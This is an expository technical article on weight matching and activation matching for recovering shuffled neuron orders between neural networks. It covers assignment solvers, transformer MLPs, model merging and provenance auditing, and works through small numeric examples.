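# Weight matching and activation matching for recovering neuron permutations between networks

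## Hidden units, shuffled copies and the assignment problem

Weight matching and activation matching are two methods for matching the hidden units of one neural network to those of another. They are needed because hidden units have no natural order. Anyone who holds a model's weights can rearrange the units, which makes the weight file look entirely different but leaves what the network computes exactly the same. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits Hecht-Nielsen with noting this symmetry in 1990. For decades it was mostly a curiosity about the geometry of training. It now also matters to people who want to know where a model came from, because any check that compares two sets of weights entry by entry will miss a rearranged copy.

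### Reordering a layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A hidden unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a layer between the input and the output. Its incoming weights are its row in the matrix before it, its outgoing weights are its column in the matrix after it, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input.

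An example network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Its nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight | Activation for input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, −1 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −2, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The output is 2·5 − 1·3 + 4·1 = 11.

Moving unit 3 to the top, with units 1 and 2 after it, corresponds to the permutation matrix P with rows (0 0 1), (1 0 0) and (0 1 0). Multiplying the first weight matrix W₁ by P on the left puts its rows in the order (−2, 1), (1, 2), (3, −1). The biases become 4, 1, −2 and the activations become 1, 5, 3. If the outgoing weights stayed in their old order, the output would be 2·1 − 1·5 + 4·3 = 9 instead of 11. The columns of the second weight matrix W₂ must therefore be reordered too, by multiplying W₂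 by the transpose Pᵀ on the right. The outgoing weights become 4, 2, −1 and the output is again 4·1 + 2·5 − 1·3 = 11. The two versions agree on every other input as well. For example, with input (3, 0) the ReLU sets unit 3 to zero and both versions output 1.

So the full recipe is W₁ → PW₁, b → Pb, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ. Write σ for the nonlinear function. Because σ acts on each unit separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering happens before or after it, and because PᵀP is the identity matrix, the two reorderings cancel:

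W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b).

Comparing the weights directly does not reveal that the two networks are the same function. Cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 for identical weights but −0.3 between the entries of W₁ and those of PW₁. By this measure, the copy is less similar to the original than a random matrix would be on average.

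In a deeper network, every hidden layer can have its own permutation. For a weight matrix between two hidden layers, the later layer's permutation reorders the rows and the earlier layer's permutation reorders the columns.

A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Three units have 6 orders, twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, and 512, a layer width that researchers use in small test networks, have about 10^1166. The total for a network is the product of the counts for its layers, as Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging*. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total for ResNet50, a common image classifier, at 10^55109, while the observable universe has at most 10^82 atoms. Trying every order is infeasible even for the single layer of 512 units, because a machine that had tested a billion billion orders every second since the Big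 Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36.

Like reordering, rescaling a unit's weights and bias can leave the network's function unchanged. In the example, doubling unit 1's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight keeps the output at 11. This rescaling causes less trouble for matching than reordering does, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length.

### Pairing units as an assignment problem

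Both methods score pairs of units instead of whole orders. Two layers of 512 units have only 262,144 possible pairs. Each pair's score measures how similar its two units' activations or weights are, depending on the method. The task is then to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.

This is the linear assignment problem (LAP). Given an n × n table of scores s, the problem is to choose an n × n table x of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row and each column, that maximizes the sum of s·x over all entries. Chu, Tran and Do (2026), in *Towards Deep Learning-Based Linear Assignment Problem Solvers for Multi-Object Tracking*, state it with costs to minimize, which is equivalent after a change of sign. Every x allowed by these rules is a permutation matrix, as they note, so the solution already has the form of a shuffle.

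Suppose the units of an original model and a suspect one score as follows.

| | Suspect unit a | Suspect unit b | Suspect unit c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Original unit 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Original unit 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Taking the highest remaining score each time gives 1–a, then 3–c, then the remaining pair, 2–b, for a total of 18. Matching unit 2 to a and unit 1 to b instead lowers unit 1's score by one point and raises unit 2's by six, for a total of 23.

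One can prove that 23 is the maximum without listing the alternatives. If the rows are given labels of 8, 7 and 7 and the columns labels of 1, 0 and 0, every score in the table is at most the sum of its row and column labels. A pairing uses each row and column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all the labels, which is 23. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, works by adjusting such labels. It builds the pairing from entries whose score equals the sum of their row and column labels, and when there are too few of these, it changes the labels until more entries qualify.

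The Jonker-Volgenant algorithm of 1987 finds the same optimum by a different method. According to *Native Rectangular Linear Assignment with Implicit Rejection* (Siv, Reme and colleagues, 2026), quick opening passes often pair off much of the table, and a shortest-path search then adds the leftover rows one at a time, rearranging earlier pairs where necessary. Moving unit 1 from a to b is one such rearrangement. SciPy, the Python library many researchers would try first, has a modified version that skips the opening passes.

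Both algorithms are exact, and according to Chu and colleagues, both take time that grows with the cube of the number of units, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about eight. For 512 units the cube is 134 million, which a modern processor handles easily, but the computation becomes substantial in wide transformers. In Chu and colleagues' tests on tables of up to 64 by 64, a compiled Hungarian solver averaged 33 microseconds. The most accurate of three neural networks they trained to predict the assignment took 140 microseconds and got about 72% of the rows right, so there is no reason to use an approximation at this size.

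The solver is exact in the sense that it finds the best pairing for a given table of scores. It returns a complete pairing for any table, even one computed from two networks with nothing in common.

### Recovery and merging

Researchers use the same solvers for two jobs that are easy to confuse.

One task is to recover the order in which someone has rearranged a model's hidden units, perhaps with further training before or after. Because this planted permutation is part of the copy's history, each proposed pair is right or wrong, and the recovery rate, which is the share of units paired with their true counterparts, measures success. Further training usually doesn't change which pairs are correct. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that training with standard optimizers such as SGD and Adam commutes with reordering: shuffling a model and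 then training it gives the same weights as training it on the same data and then shuffling. There are exceptions, such as a learning rate that depends on a unit's position in the layer. Otherwise, each original unit has one true counterpart in the copy however long the fine-tuning lasted, though it may become harder to find.

Most fine-tuned models need no permutation recovery because nobody has shuffled their units. Recovery is useful when someone may have shuffled them to hide where a model came from. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists parameter permutation, along with fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging, among the changes an attacker might use to obscure a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that one of their tests, which gives exact p-values for whether two models were initialized independently, is unlikely to detect a copy whose units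 an adversary has shuffled after fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists deliberate hiding of provenance among the unsolved problems in tracing models.

The other job is merging, which aims to average two models that started from different random weights into one model that still works. Averaging fails badly if unit 3 of one network detects edges and unit 3 of the other detects color, so Ainsworth and colleagues first permute the hidden units of one model to make it as similar as possible to the other. They judge the result by the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights exceeds the average loss of the two endpoints. For a pair of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they reduced the barrier to zero.

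Independently trained networks have no original shuffle to recover, and unit 3 of one may have no counterpart in the other. There may not even be a permutation good enough for merging. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a counterexample, with weights that ordinary training would not produce, in which no permutation keeps the loss low along the straight line between the two models. Merging and recovery also differ in which mistakes matter. If two units in a layer do nearly the same thing, swapping them hardly affects a merged model but counts as two wrong pairs in recovery. A low loss barrier is therefore weak evidence that a method can undo a shuffle, and a permutation that merges two models well does not show that one of them came from the other.

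Recovering permutations can help an auditor check a declared training history. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a developer hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training), and the auditor tests whether they lead to the final model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a similar check for agreements between states, in which the verifier re-runs training between randomly sampled neighboring checkpoints. Re-running training tests the steps between checkpoints but provides little evidence about the starting point. Choi and colleagues note that a dishonest developer can declare the finished weights to be the initial ones, or choose a supposedly random start close to them. They address this by having the developer commit to a random seed beforehand, but that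 doesn't help with a model that already exists. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) adds that released checkpoints lack the training records such a check needs and that their documentation can be false. The auditor is then left with comparing the model's weights with those of known models. A developer who secretly started from someone else's model could shuffle its units first, and the comparison would show nothing until the auditor undid the shuffle.

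### The parts of a transformer block

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back, so all layers share the same coordinates for the residual stream.

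The layers are grouped into blocks, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens through several parallel heads, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another, and the value and output matrices determine what the head adds to the residual stream.

The MLP treats each token separately, and it is the part that most resembles the three-unit network. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed replacing its first matrix with a pair whose outputs multiply each other, and most large language models now have some version of this gated MLP. *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues the layer computes

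f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate projection G and the up projection U each turn the d numbers of the residual stream into h hidden ones, and the down projection D turns the h products back into d numbers. Hidden unit j thus owns row j of G, row j of U and column j of D, which makes 3d weights in all, and its activation is the product of its gate value and its up value. When the gate value is zero the unit adds nothing to the stream, however large the up value.

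Reordering works as before, with one more matrix: G → PG, U → PU, D → DPᵀ. The gate and up projections have to move together because entry j of one multiplies entry j of the other. Rescaling can also flip signs, since multiplying row j of U and column j of D by −1 leaves the output unchanged. A disguised unit's up row can therefore point in exactly the opposite direction from the original's. Code also has to account for the matrices' orientation. *Prox* writes the stream as a row vector, which transposes all three matrices and makes each unit a column of the gate and up projections.

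The hidden units of one MLP can be put in any order without changing the rest of the model. Attention heads can also be reordered, but all of a head's matrices must move together, and where heads share key and value matrices, the new order must preserve that sharing. The coordinates of the residual stream are the most constrained, because the same reordering must be applied to the token embeddings, every matrix in every block that reads from or writes to the stream, and the final output layer.

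## Activation matching

Reordering the hidden units in a layer does not change any unit's activation on any input. Someone with two models can therefore run the same inputs, called probe data, through both and look for units with the same activations.

### From activations to a permutation

Suppose a layer has d units and the probe data consist of n inputs. The layer's activations in the original model A form a d × n matrix Z_A, with one row per unit and one column per input. The activations in the suspect model B on the same inputs form Z_B. In a language model, each token supplies a column, so even a short text yields hundreds. The columns of the two matrices must correspond, so both models must split the text into the same tokens.

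Ainsworth and colleagues derive the matching from ordinary least squares. They look for the permutation matrix P that minimizes the sum of squared differences between PZ_B and Z_A. An unrestricted matrix would fit better, but it could blend several units into one. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, point out that general linear maps do not commute with the nonlinear function, so rewriting the weights with one would change what the network computes.

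Write ‖Z‖² for the sum of the squares of all entries of Z, and ⟨X, Y⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of X and Y. Then

‖Z_A − PZ_B‖² = ‖Z_A‖² + ‖PZ_B‖² − 2⟨Z_A, PZ_B⟩.

Only the last term depends on P, because reordering the rows of Z_B leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. Minimizing the distance therefore means maximizing

⟨Z_A, PZ_B⟩ = ⟨P, Z_A Z_Bᵀ⟩.

Entry (i, j) of Z_A Z_Bᵀ is the inner product of unit i's activations in A with unit j's activations in B. Finding the best permutation P is a linear assignment problem with these inner products as the scores.

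In the earlier three-unit example, units a, b and c of the shuffled copy are the original network's units 3, 1 and 2. On the inputs (2, 1) and (3, 0), unit 1 has activations 5 and 4, unit 2 has 3 and 7, and unit 3 has 1 and 0. The scores are as follows.

| | Copy unit a | Copy unit b | Copy unit c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 5 | 41 | 43 |
| Original unit 2 | 3 | 43 | 58 |
| Original unit 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

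Picking the highest-scoring column in each row assigns c to both unit 1 and unit 2, b to unit 3, and a to no unit. Unit 1 scores higher with c than with its true counterpart, b, only because c has larger activations. The assignment solver must use every column exactly once, and its best total is 41 + 58 + 1 = 100, for the pairs 1–b, 2–c and 3–a. The next-best assignment totals 87. The winning pairs are the true ones, even though one of them has the lowest score in the table. The squared distance between the matched activations is 100 + 100 − 2·100 = 0.

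Solving this problem for every layer gives the permutations that reorder B's weights and biases. The layers can be solved in any order or in parallel, because no layer's score table depends on the permutation chosen for another. Reordering one layer, with the compensating change to the next weight matrix, leaves the next layer's activations unchanged. In weight matching, which uses no data, a layer's scores depend on the permutations chosen for other layers.

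### Centering and scaling

Raw inner products favor units with large activations, and anyone who disguises a model can exploit this. Suppose the copier also rescales unit a, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10. Column a of the table becomes 50, 30, 10. The wrong pairs 1–a, 2–c and 3–b now have the highest total, 113.

Dividing every row of Z_A and Z_B by its length turns the scores into cosine similarities and removes this effect. In the example, the true pairs then score exactly 1, and the others 0.88, 0.78 and 0.39. Subtracting each unit's mean before dividing gives the correlation, which measures whether two units rise and fall together. Without this step, two units that are always positive can look similar whatever they respond to. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, center and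 standardize because the size of the activations varies greatly in some pretrained text transformers. In a gated MLP, taking the absolute value of the correlation is also sensible, since flipping the signs of a unit's up and down weights turns a correlation of 1 into −1.

Matching by correlation needs slightly more data, because with two inputs every correlation is either 1 or −1. Units 1 and 3 both have a lower activation on (3, 0) than on (2, 1), so their correlation is 1 and correlation cannot distinguish them. Adding the input (0, 1) fixes this. The true pairs still have a correlation of 1, while the other pairs have correlations of 0.43, −0.76 and −0.91.

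Researchers disagree on how much the choice of score matters. Tatro and colleagues found, in tests on a small image network, that correlation clearly outperformed squared distance, and that activations taken after the nonlinear function outperformed those taken before it. Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlation and least squares worked equally well, and preferred least squares because it is easier to implement. Both results come from connecting independently trained networks, so neither shows how well the scores recover a planted permutation. For a suspected copy, correlation is the safer choice because a copier can rescale neurons without harming the network, and rescaling doesn't affect correlation.

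### Development and variants

Activation matching grew out of *Convergent Learning* (2015), in which Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and computed the correlation between every pair of units in corresponding layers. They then used "semi-matching" to pair each unit with the one it correlated with most, even if several units shared that partner, and one-to-one matching to give each unit a different partner.

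The two procedures agreed for most units with a strong counterpart. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and the other five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. An exact copy of a network has no surplus units, so one-to-one matching is correct in that case. When Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

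Tatro and colleagues used the pairing to reorder one network's weights to match another's, then searched for a curve of low loss between the two networks. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line and added the least-squares derivation.

Later variants mostly deal with units that have no good partner. *PLeaS* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) computes the usual permutation but merges only the k pairs in each layer whose activations are closest. It keeps all other units of both models, so a layer of d units grows to 2d − k. It then fits the merged model's weights by least squares, layer by layer, so that its activations approximate the average of the two models' matched activations.

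The tests used image classifiers that started from different random weights and then specialized in different styles of picture, such as clip art and paintings. At the original size, the merged models averaged 38.6% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Git Re-Basin and 57.4% for running both models and combining their outputs. Every unit has to be merged at that size, so the gain comes from the least-squares step and not from partial matching. Partial matching helps when the merged model can be larger. For pairs that shared a starting model, making the merged network 20% larger raised accuracy on clip art from 59.6% to 64.2%, close to the 64.4% from running both. Someone trying to recover a permutation could similarly accept only the clearest pairs and leave the rest undecided.

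Zhu and colleagues match layers of unequal width by padding the smaller one with rows of zeros. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which cut the MLP width from 14,336 units to 8,192. Matching the activations of the first MLP indicated which units had probably survived, and they were spread over the whole layer, not just the first 8,192 positions.

With three or more models, separate pairwise matchings can contradict one another. Crisostomi notes that following a unit's matches from model A to B to C and back to A does not generally lead back to the same unit. If the models are shuffled copies of one model, the true permutations always lead back to the starting unit, so a failed round trip means at least one matched pair is wrong.

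### Exact copies

For an exact shuffled copy, the planted permutation brings the squared distance to zero. Another permutation can also reach zero only if different units in the same network have identical activations on every probe input. The probe data therefore only need to distinguish the units, and a single input can be enough. For example, the input (2, 1) gives activations of 5, 3 and 1, and least-squares matching amounts to sorting both models' activations and pairing them by rank.

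In larger networks with smooth nonlinear functions, exact ties between units are rare on an input that wasn't chosen to produce them. ReLU layers need a few more inputs to tell units apart because many units output zero at once. If each of 512 units output zero on a random half of all inputs, one input would leave about 256 of them tied at zero. After 20 inputs, only about one such layer in 2,000 would still contain a unit that had output zero every time.

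### Silent and duplicate units

A unit that stays at zero on all the probe data has a row of zeros in the activation matrix, so its inner product with every unit in the other network is zero. Its correlation with them is undefined (zero divided by zero), so the code has to handle that case separately. If a layer has only one silent unit, its partner can be found by elimination. If it has two, swapping their partners doesn't change the total score, so the solver's choice is arbitrary. The same is true of two units with identical activations and, when the score is correlation, of two units whose activations differ only in scale and offset.

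A group of m indistinguishable units has m! equally good pairings. A random pairing gets one unit right on average, whatever the size of the group. If 50 of a layer's 512 units are silent, the expected recovery rate is therefore about 90% (463 of 512), even if the copy is exact and the matching is otherwise perfect. Ranking pairs by the distance between their activations, as PLeaS does, puts silent pairs first because their distance is zero. This does little harm in merging but would mislead anyone who assumed that the closest pairs were the most certain.

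More probe data helps only if it activates the silent units. A unit that responds only to French stays silent on any amount of English text, but a few French sentences would identify it. No probe data can identify a unit that no input activates, or distinguish two units that have the same incoming weights and bias. Only the weights can distinguish such units, for example if the two duplicates have different outgoing weights.

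### Retrained copies

After further training, true counterparts no longer agree exactly. Let w be a unit's incoming weights in the original and h the vector that its layer receives on some input. Retraining changes the weights to w + δ. It also changes the earlier layers, so the same input now reaches this layer as h + ε. With everything written in the original's order and the bias left aside, the unit's value before the nonlinear function changes by

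(w + δ)·(h + ε) − w·h = δ·h + w·ε + δ·ε.

The term δ·h comes from the unit's own retraining, while w·ε comes from changes in earlier layers and would be there even if the unit's weights had not changed. All units in the layer receive the same shift ε, which can build up with depth as each layer adds its own changes.

An auditor can remove the shift a layer inherits from earlier layers by recording the vectors that enter that layer in the original and feeding them to the same layer of the copy. This works for a transformer's MLP as long as nobody has reordered the residual stream. In a plain chain of layers, the auditor must first undo the previous layer's permutation, so the layers can no longer be matched independently.

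Activation matching still pairs units correctly after retraining as long as each unit's activations remain more similar to its counterpart's than to those of the alternatives. Units with nearly identical activations are the first to be confused, because a small change is enough to change which one is the closest match.

A limited sample also adds noise, which shrinks as the sample grows, unlike the changes caused by retraining. With 100 independent inputs, the measured correlation between two unrelated units is typically off by about 0.1, and the highest correlation among 511 wrong partners is about 0.3. With 10,000 inputs, that highest correlation falls to about 0.03. Neighboring tokens in a text are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count.

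### Choosing the probe data

Beyond a moderate amount, extra data seem to make little difference. Tatro and colleagues obtained the same alignment from 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images for networks trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-100. Verma and Elbayad usually used about 100,000 sentences from books to match independently trained BERT models, which are text transformers. When they varied the number, the loss barrier showed no clear trend. They attribute the small variations to the content of the sentences, and suspect that the type and quality of the text matter more than its quantity, though they did not test this. Even after matching, the average correlation between paired units stayed at or below 0.3. They suggest sparse activation as a possible reason, since some pretrained transformers have units that rarely fire.

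Activation matching can use probe data other than the training data. Nasery and colleagues replaced the specialized image sets with ImageNet and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy at the original model size. The loss was under four points when the models being merged had been trained to recognize different kinds of objects. However, all of the networks had been trained on ImageNet before they were specialized, so the probe data was not new to them.

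Activation matching can work on language models even when the input text is meaningless. Zhu and colleagues ran sequences of uniformly random tokens through 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and matched their MLP activations. For every pair with a common origin, the matching followed the units' existing order so closely that the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. This rules out chance but does not measure the share of units paired correctly. They used Wikipedia text for a different test, which compares a matching of gate activations with a matching of up activations. The two tests differ in more than their inputs, so their results do not show which kind of text is better. Random tokens are easy to generate and favor no subject, but they may not activate units that respond to grammar or to long passages. Natural text activates more of what the model has learned, though it misses whatever the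 sample does not cover.

A third option is to skip the text and feed random vectors directly into a layer, as Zhu and colleagues do with Gaussian vectors when they retrain single MLP layers to imitate the originals. The effect on matching is easiest to see before the nonlinear function and without biases. If both layers receive the same inputs, stored as the columns of a matrix X, then Z_A = W_A X and Z_B = W_B X, and the score table is

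Z_A Z_Bᵀ = W_A (XXᵀ) W_Bᵀ.

The matrix XXᵀ determines how much each input direction contributes to the scores. With natural text, the directions in which the inputs are largest dominate. With many independent Gaussian vectors of unit variance, XXᵀ is close to n times the identity matrix, so all directions contribute equally and the table of scores is close to n W_A W_Bᵀ. Each entry is then about n times the inner product of the two units' incoming weights, which can be computed without running either model.

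## Weight matching

Weight matching pairs units by comparing their weights directly, so it needs no probe data. In a network with one hidden layer, it requires solving one assignment problem. Deeper networks are harder to match because the order of one layer's units determines the order of each unit's incoming weights in the next layer.

### One hidden layer

Two models that take the same inputs, such as the pixels of an image, receive them in the same order, so row i of the original's first weight matrix can be compared entry by entry with row j of the suspect's. In the three-unit example, the inner products of the incoming weights are as follows.

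| | Copy unit a | Copy unit b | Copy unit c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Original unit 2 | −7 | 1 | 10 |
| Original unit 3 | 5 | 0 | −7 |

The best assignment totals 20 and consists of the true pairs, 1–b, 2–c and 3–a.

The outputs have a known order too, so outgoing weights can be compared in the same way. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) joins each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector, its signature, and finds the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between signatures. In the larger of its two networks, each of the 1,024 hidden units has a signature of 2,822 numbers. A bias can be added as one more entry, since it acts like a weight on an input that always equals 1. If one network is an exact copy of the other with its units reordered, true counterparts have a distance of zero. A wrong pair can also have a distance of zero only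 if two units in the same network have identical signatures, and swapping those units leaves the network unchanged.

Rescaling breaks this exact agreement. In a ReLU network, an auditor can restore it by dividing each unit's incoming weights and bias, in both models, by the length of the vector they form, and multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by the same length. In a deeper network, the auditor has to work through the layers from input to output, because rescaling a unit also changes the incoming weights of the next layer.

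A transformer's MLP also has a single hidden layer, so if nobody has reordered the residual stream, one assignment problem per MLP is enough.

### Why depth makes the problem hard

In a network with two hidden layers, the middle weight matrix of a shuffled copy has its rows in one unknown order and its columns in another. Comparing its rows with the original's requires the first layer's permutation, to put the columns back in order. Comparing its columns, which are the first layer's outgoing weights, requires the second layer's permutation, to put the rows back in order.

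Weight matching therefore treats all layers as one problem. Let the models have L weight matrices and so L − 1 hidden layers, and let P_ℓ be the permutation that puts the suspect's layer ℓ into the original's order. P₀ and P_L are identity matrices because the inputs and outputs have a known order. Leaving out biases, the aim is to minimize

Σ ‖W_ℓ^A − P_ℓ W_ℓ^B P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ‖²,

where the sum runs over all L weight matrices. As with activations, this is equivalent to maximizing

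Σ ⟨W_ℓ^A, P_ℓ W_ℓ^B P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ⟩.

In weight matching, the score for pairing two units depends on the pairs chosen in neighboring layers, whereas in a linear assignment problem each pair has a fixed score.

Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for more than two weight matrices, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Their lemma also states that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. Their proof in the appendix establishes a somewhat weaker claim, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best.

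The proof uses a single matrix with unknown orders on both sides. This corresponds to a three-matrix network whose first and last matrices are all zeros, so knowing the order of the inputs and outputs doesn't help. An exact shuffled copy of an ordinary network is much easier to match. If no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, one pass from input to output recovers every permutation. Matching the rows of the first matrix exactly gives the column order of the second, whose rows can then be matched the same way, and so on.

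That single pass is unreliable once the weights differ, because it ignores outgoing weights and never revisits a decision. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example of two networks whose first hidden layers have nearly equal incoming weights, 1 and 1 + ε. The signal passes through the first unit in one network and the second unit in the other. A single pass pairs the units by the negligible difference ε, so averaging the networks gives about half the correct output. Considering the outgoing weights as well gives the right pairing.

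### Solving one layer at a time

Ainsworth and colleagues approximate the solution by coordinate descent, which holds all the permutations fixed except one. Only two terms of the sum contain P_ℓ, and together they equal ⟨P_ℓ, C_ℓ⟩, where

C_ℓ = W_ℓ^A P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}^A)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}^B.

Entry (i, j) of C_ℓ is the inner product of the two units' incoming weights plus the inner product of their outgoing weights, with the suspect's neighboring layers reordered by the current permutation estimates. Finding the best P_ℓ is then a linear assignment problem. The algorithm starts with every permutation set to the identity. It then visits the hidden layers in random order, solves each layer's problem, and repeats until a full pass changes nothing. In a convolutional network, a unit is a channel with one filter for each incoming channel, so the inner products also run over the positions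 within each filter.

This worked example of an update uses a network with one input, two hidden layers of two units each, one output and no biases. The copy has the two units in each hidden layer swapped. Each pair of parentheses below holds one row of a matrix.

| | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1), (2) | (5, 1), (0, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Copy | (2), (1) | (4, 0), (1, 5) | (1, 3) |

Both networks turn a positive input x into 29x. Suppose the algorithm starts with the first hidden layer, while the second layer is still in file order. Original unit 1 and copy unit a have incoming weights 1 and 2, with product 2. Their outgoing weights are (5, 0) and (4, 1), with inner product 20. The table below shows the incoming plus outgoing scores for all pairs.

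| | Copy unit a | Copy unit b |
|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 2 + 20 = 22 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Original unit 2 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 2 + 20 = 22 |

In the first hidden layer, keeping the current order scores 44 and swapping the units scores 13, so the algorithm wrongly keeps the order. It makes the same mistake in the second hidden layer, where keeping the order scores 46 and swapping scores 20. Neither layer has changed, so the algorithm stops with every unit paired incorrectly.

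The joint score at this point is 50, and the true permutations would score 57. Reaching them requires swapping neurons in both layers, but swapping only in the first lowers the score to 19, and swapping only in the second lowers it to 24. An algorithm that changes one layer at a time and accepts only improvements therefore cannot reach the true permutations from here.

The same rule guarantees that the algorithm terminates. If it keeps the current order whenever there is a tie, every change raises the joint score, so it can never return to an earlier set of permutations, and there are only finitely many sets. When it stops, changing any single layer's permutation cannot raise the score further, but the permutations may still be incorrect.

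### Getting out of a wrong answer

The known order of the inputs is enough to solve the two-unit example. If the first update uses only incoming weights, swapping the first layer's units scores 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 and keeping their order scores 4, so the algorithm swaps them. Once the first layer is correct, swapping the second layer's units scores 52 and keeping their order scores 14, so the algorithm swaps these too and the joint score reaches 57.

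Random starting points also help. If exactly one of the two layers starts in the right order, updating the other layer first corrects it, but updating the correctly ordered layer first puts it in the wrong order. An auditor can run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the result with the highest joint score. For an exact copy, the auditor can also use the squared distance between the matched weights to decide whether to continue, since it is zero for the true permutations and 14 for the wrong answer above.

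Activation matching can give weight matching a starting point because it solves each layer separately. On the input 1, the first hidden layer's activations are 1 and 2 in the original and 2 and 1 in the copy. The second layer's are 7 and 8 in the original and 8 and 7 in the copy. Activation matching pairs the neurons correctly in both layers, so weight matching has nothing to change.

In larger networks, the known order of the inputs is often enough to start the matching well without special treatment. Suppose the weights behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, and a network has 784 inputs (the pixels of a small digit image) and 512 units in each hidden layer. In the first update of the first hidden layer, a true pair scores about 784 from its incoming weights, while a wrong pair's total score is typically within about 36 of zero. The outgoing weights are still in the wrong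 order, but they add too little noise to matter. Once the first layer is in the correct order, the second layer can be matched against it, and the correct order spreads inward from both ends of the network. In a network with one input and ten units per layer, a true pair's incoming weights score only about 1 and the noise is about 3, so the first update is close to a guess.

In a handful of experiments on shuffled copies of networks, Ainsworth and colleagues recovered the random permutation exactly in three or four passes over the layers. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) matched every unit correctly in shuffled copies of a five-layer network with random weights, the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18, and neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which encode 3D scenes.

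In *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022) found that weight matching can fail in small networks. They shuffled 50 networks in each of nine settings, which combined two, four or eight hidden layers with random weights or weights trained on simple polynomials. Weight matching fell short of exact recovery in seven settings. In the example they show, which has two hidden layers of ten units, it misplaced only a few units. Small width probably explains much of the error, but the errors also shrank as the networks got deeper, which the noise estimate above does not predict.

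The objective, rather than the search, can also cause a wrong answer. Horioka and colleagues give a three-layer example in which weight matching stops at an order that differs from the one they label correct. But that labeled order has a lower joint score than the one the algorithm found, so restarts cannot help and even a perfect optimizer would not return it. This does not happen with an exact copy, because no permutations can score higher than the true ones.

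*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) applied weight matching to pairs of networks that had begun training from identical weights and then drifted apart. For its vision transformers and BERT models, the matching returned only the identity permutation. The units may have kept their positions, or the algorithm, which starts from the identity, may have got stuck there. An auditor can distinguish these explanations by randomly shuffling the suspect model's units before matching, then combining the recovered permutation with the known shuffle. If different shuffles lead to the same pairs of units, the starting point does not explain the result.

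### Relaxing the permutations

Several methods try to avoid these traps by changing all layers at once. A permutation matrix cannot change by a small amount, so most of these methods temporarily allow entries between zero and one. An entry of 0.6 then means that a pair of neurons is favored but not yet fixed.

The Sinkhorn operator turns any table of scores X into such a soft permutation. It replaces each entry x with exp(x/τ), then alternately divides every row by its sum and every column by its sum until all the sums are close to 1. The temperature τ controls how soft the result is. In the two-unit example, where the incoming weights alone favored the swap by 5 to 4, the operator gives each swapped pair a weight of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the solution of the assignment problem. *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks*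 (2018) used this operator to replace the assignment solver inside neural networks, because gradients can pass through it.

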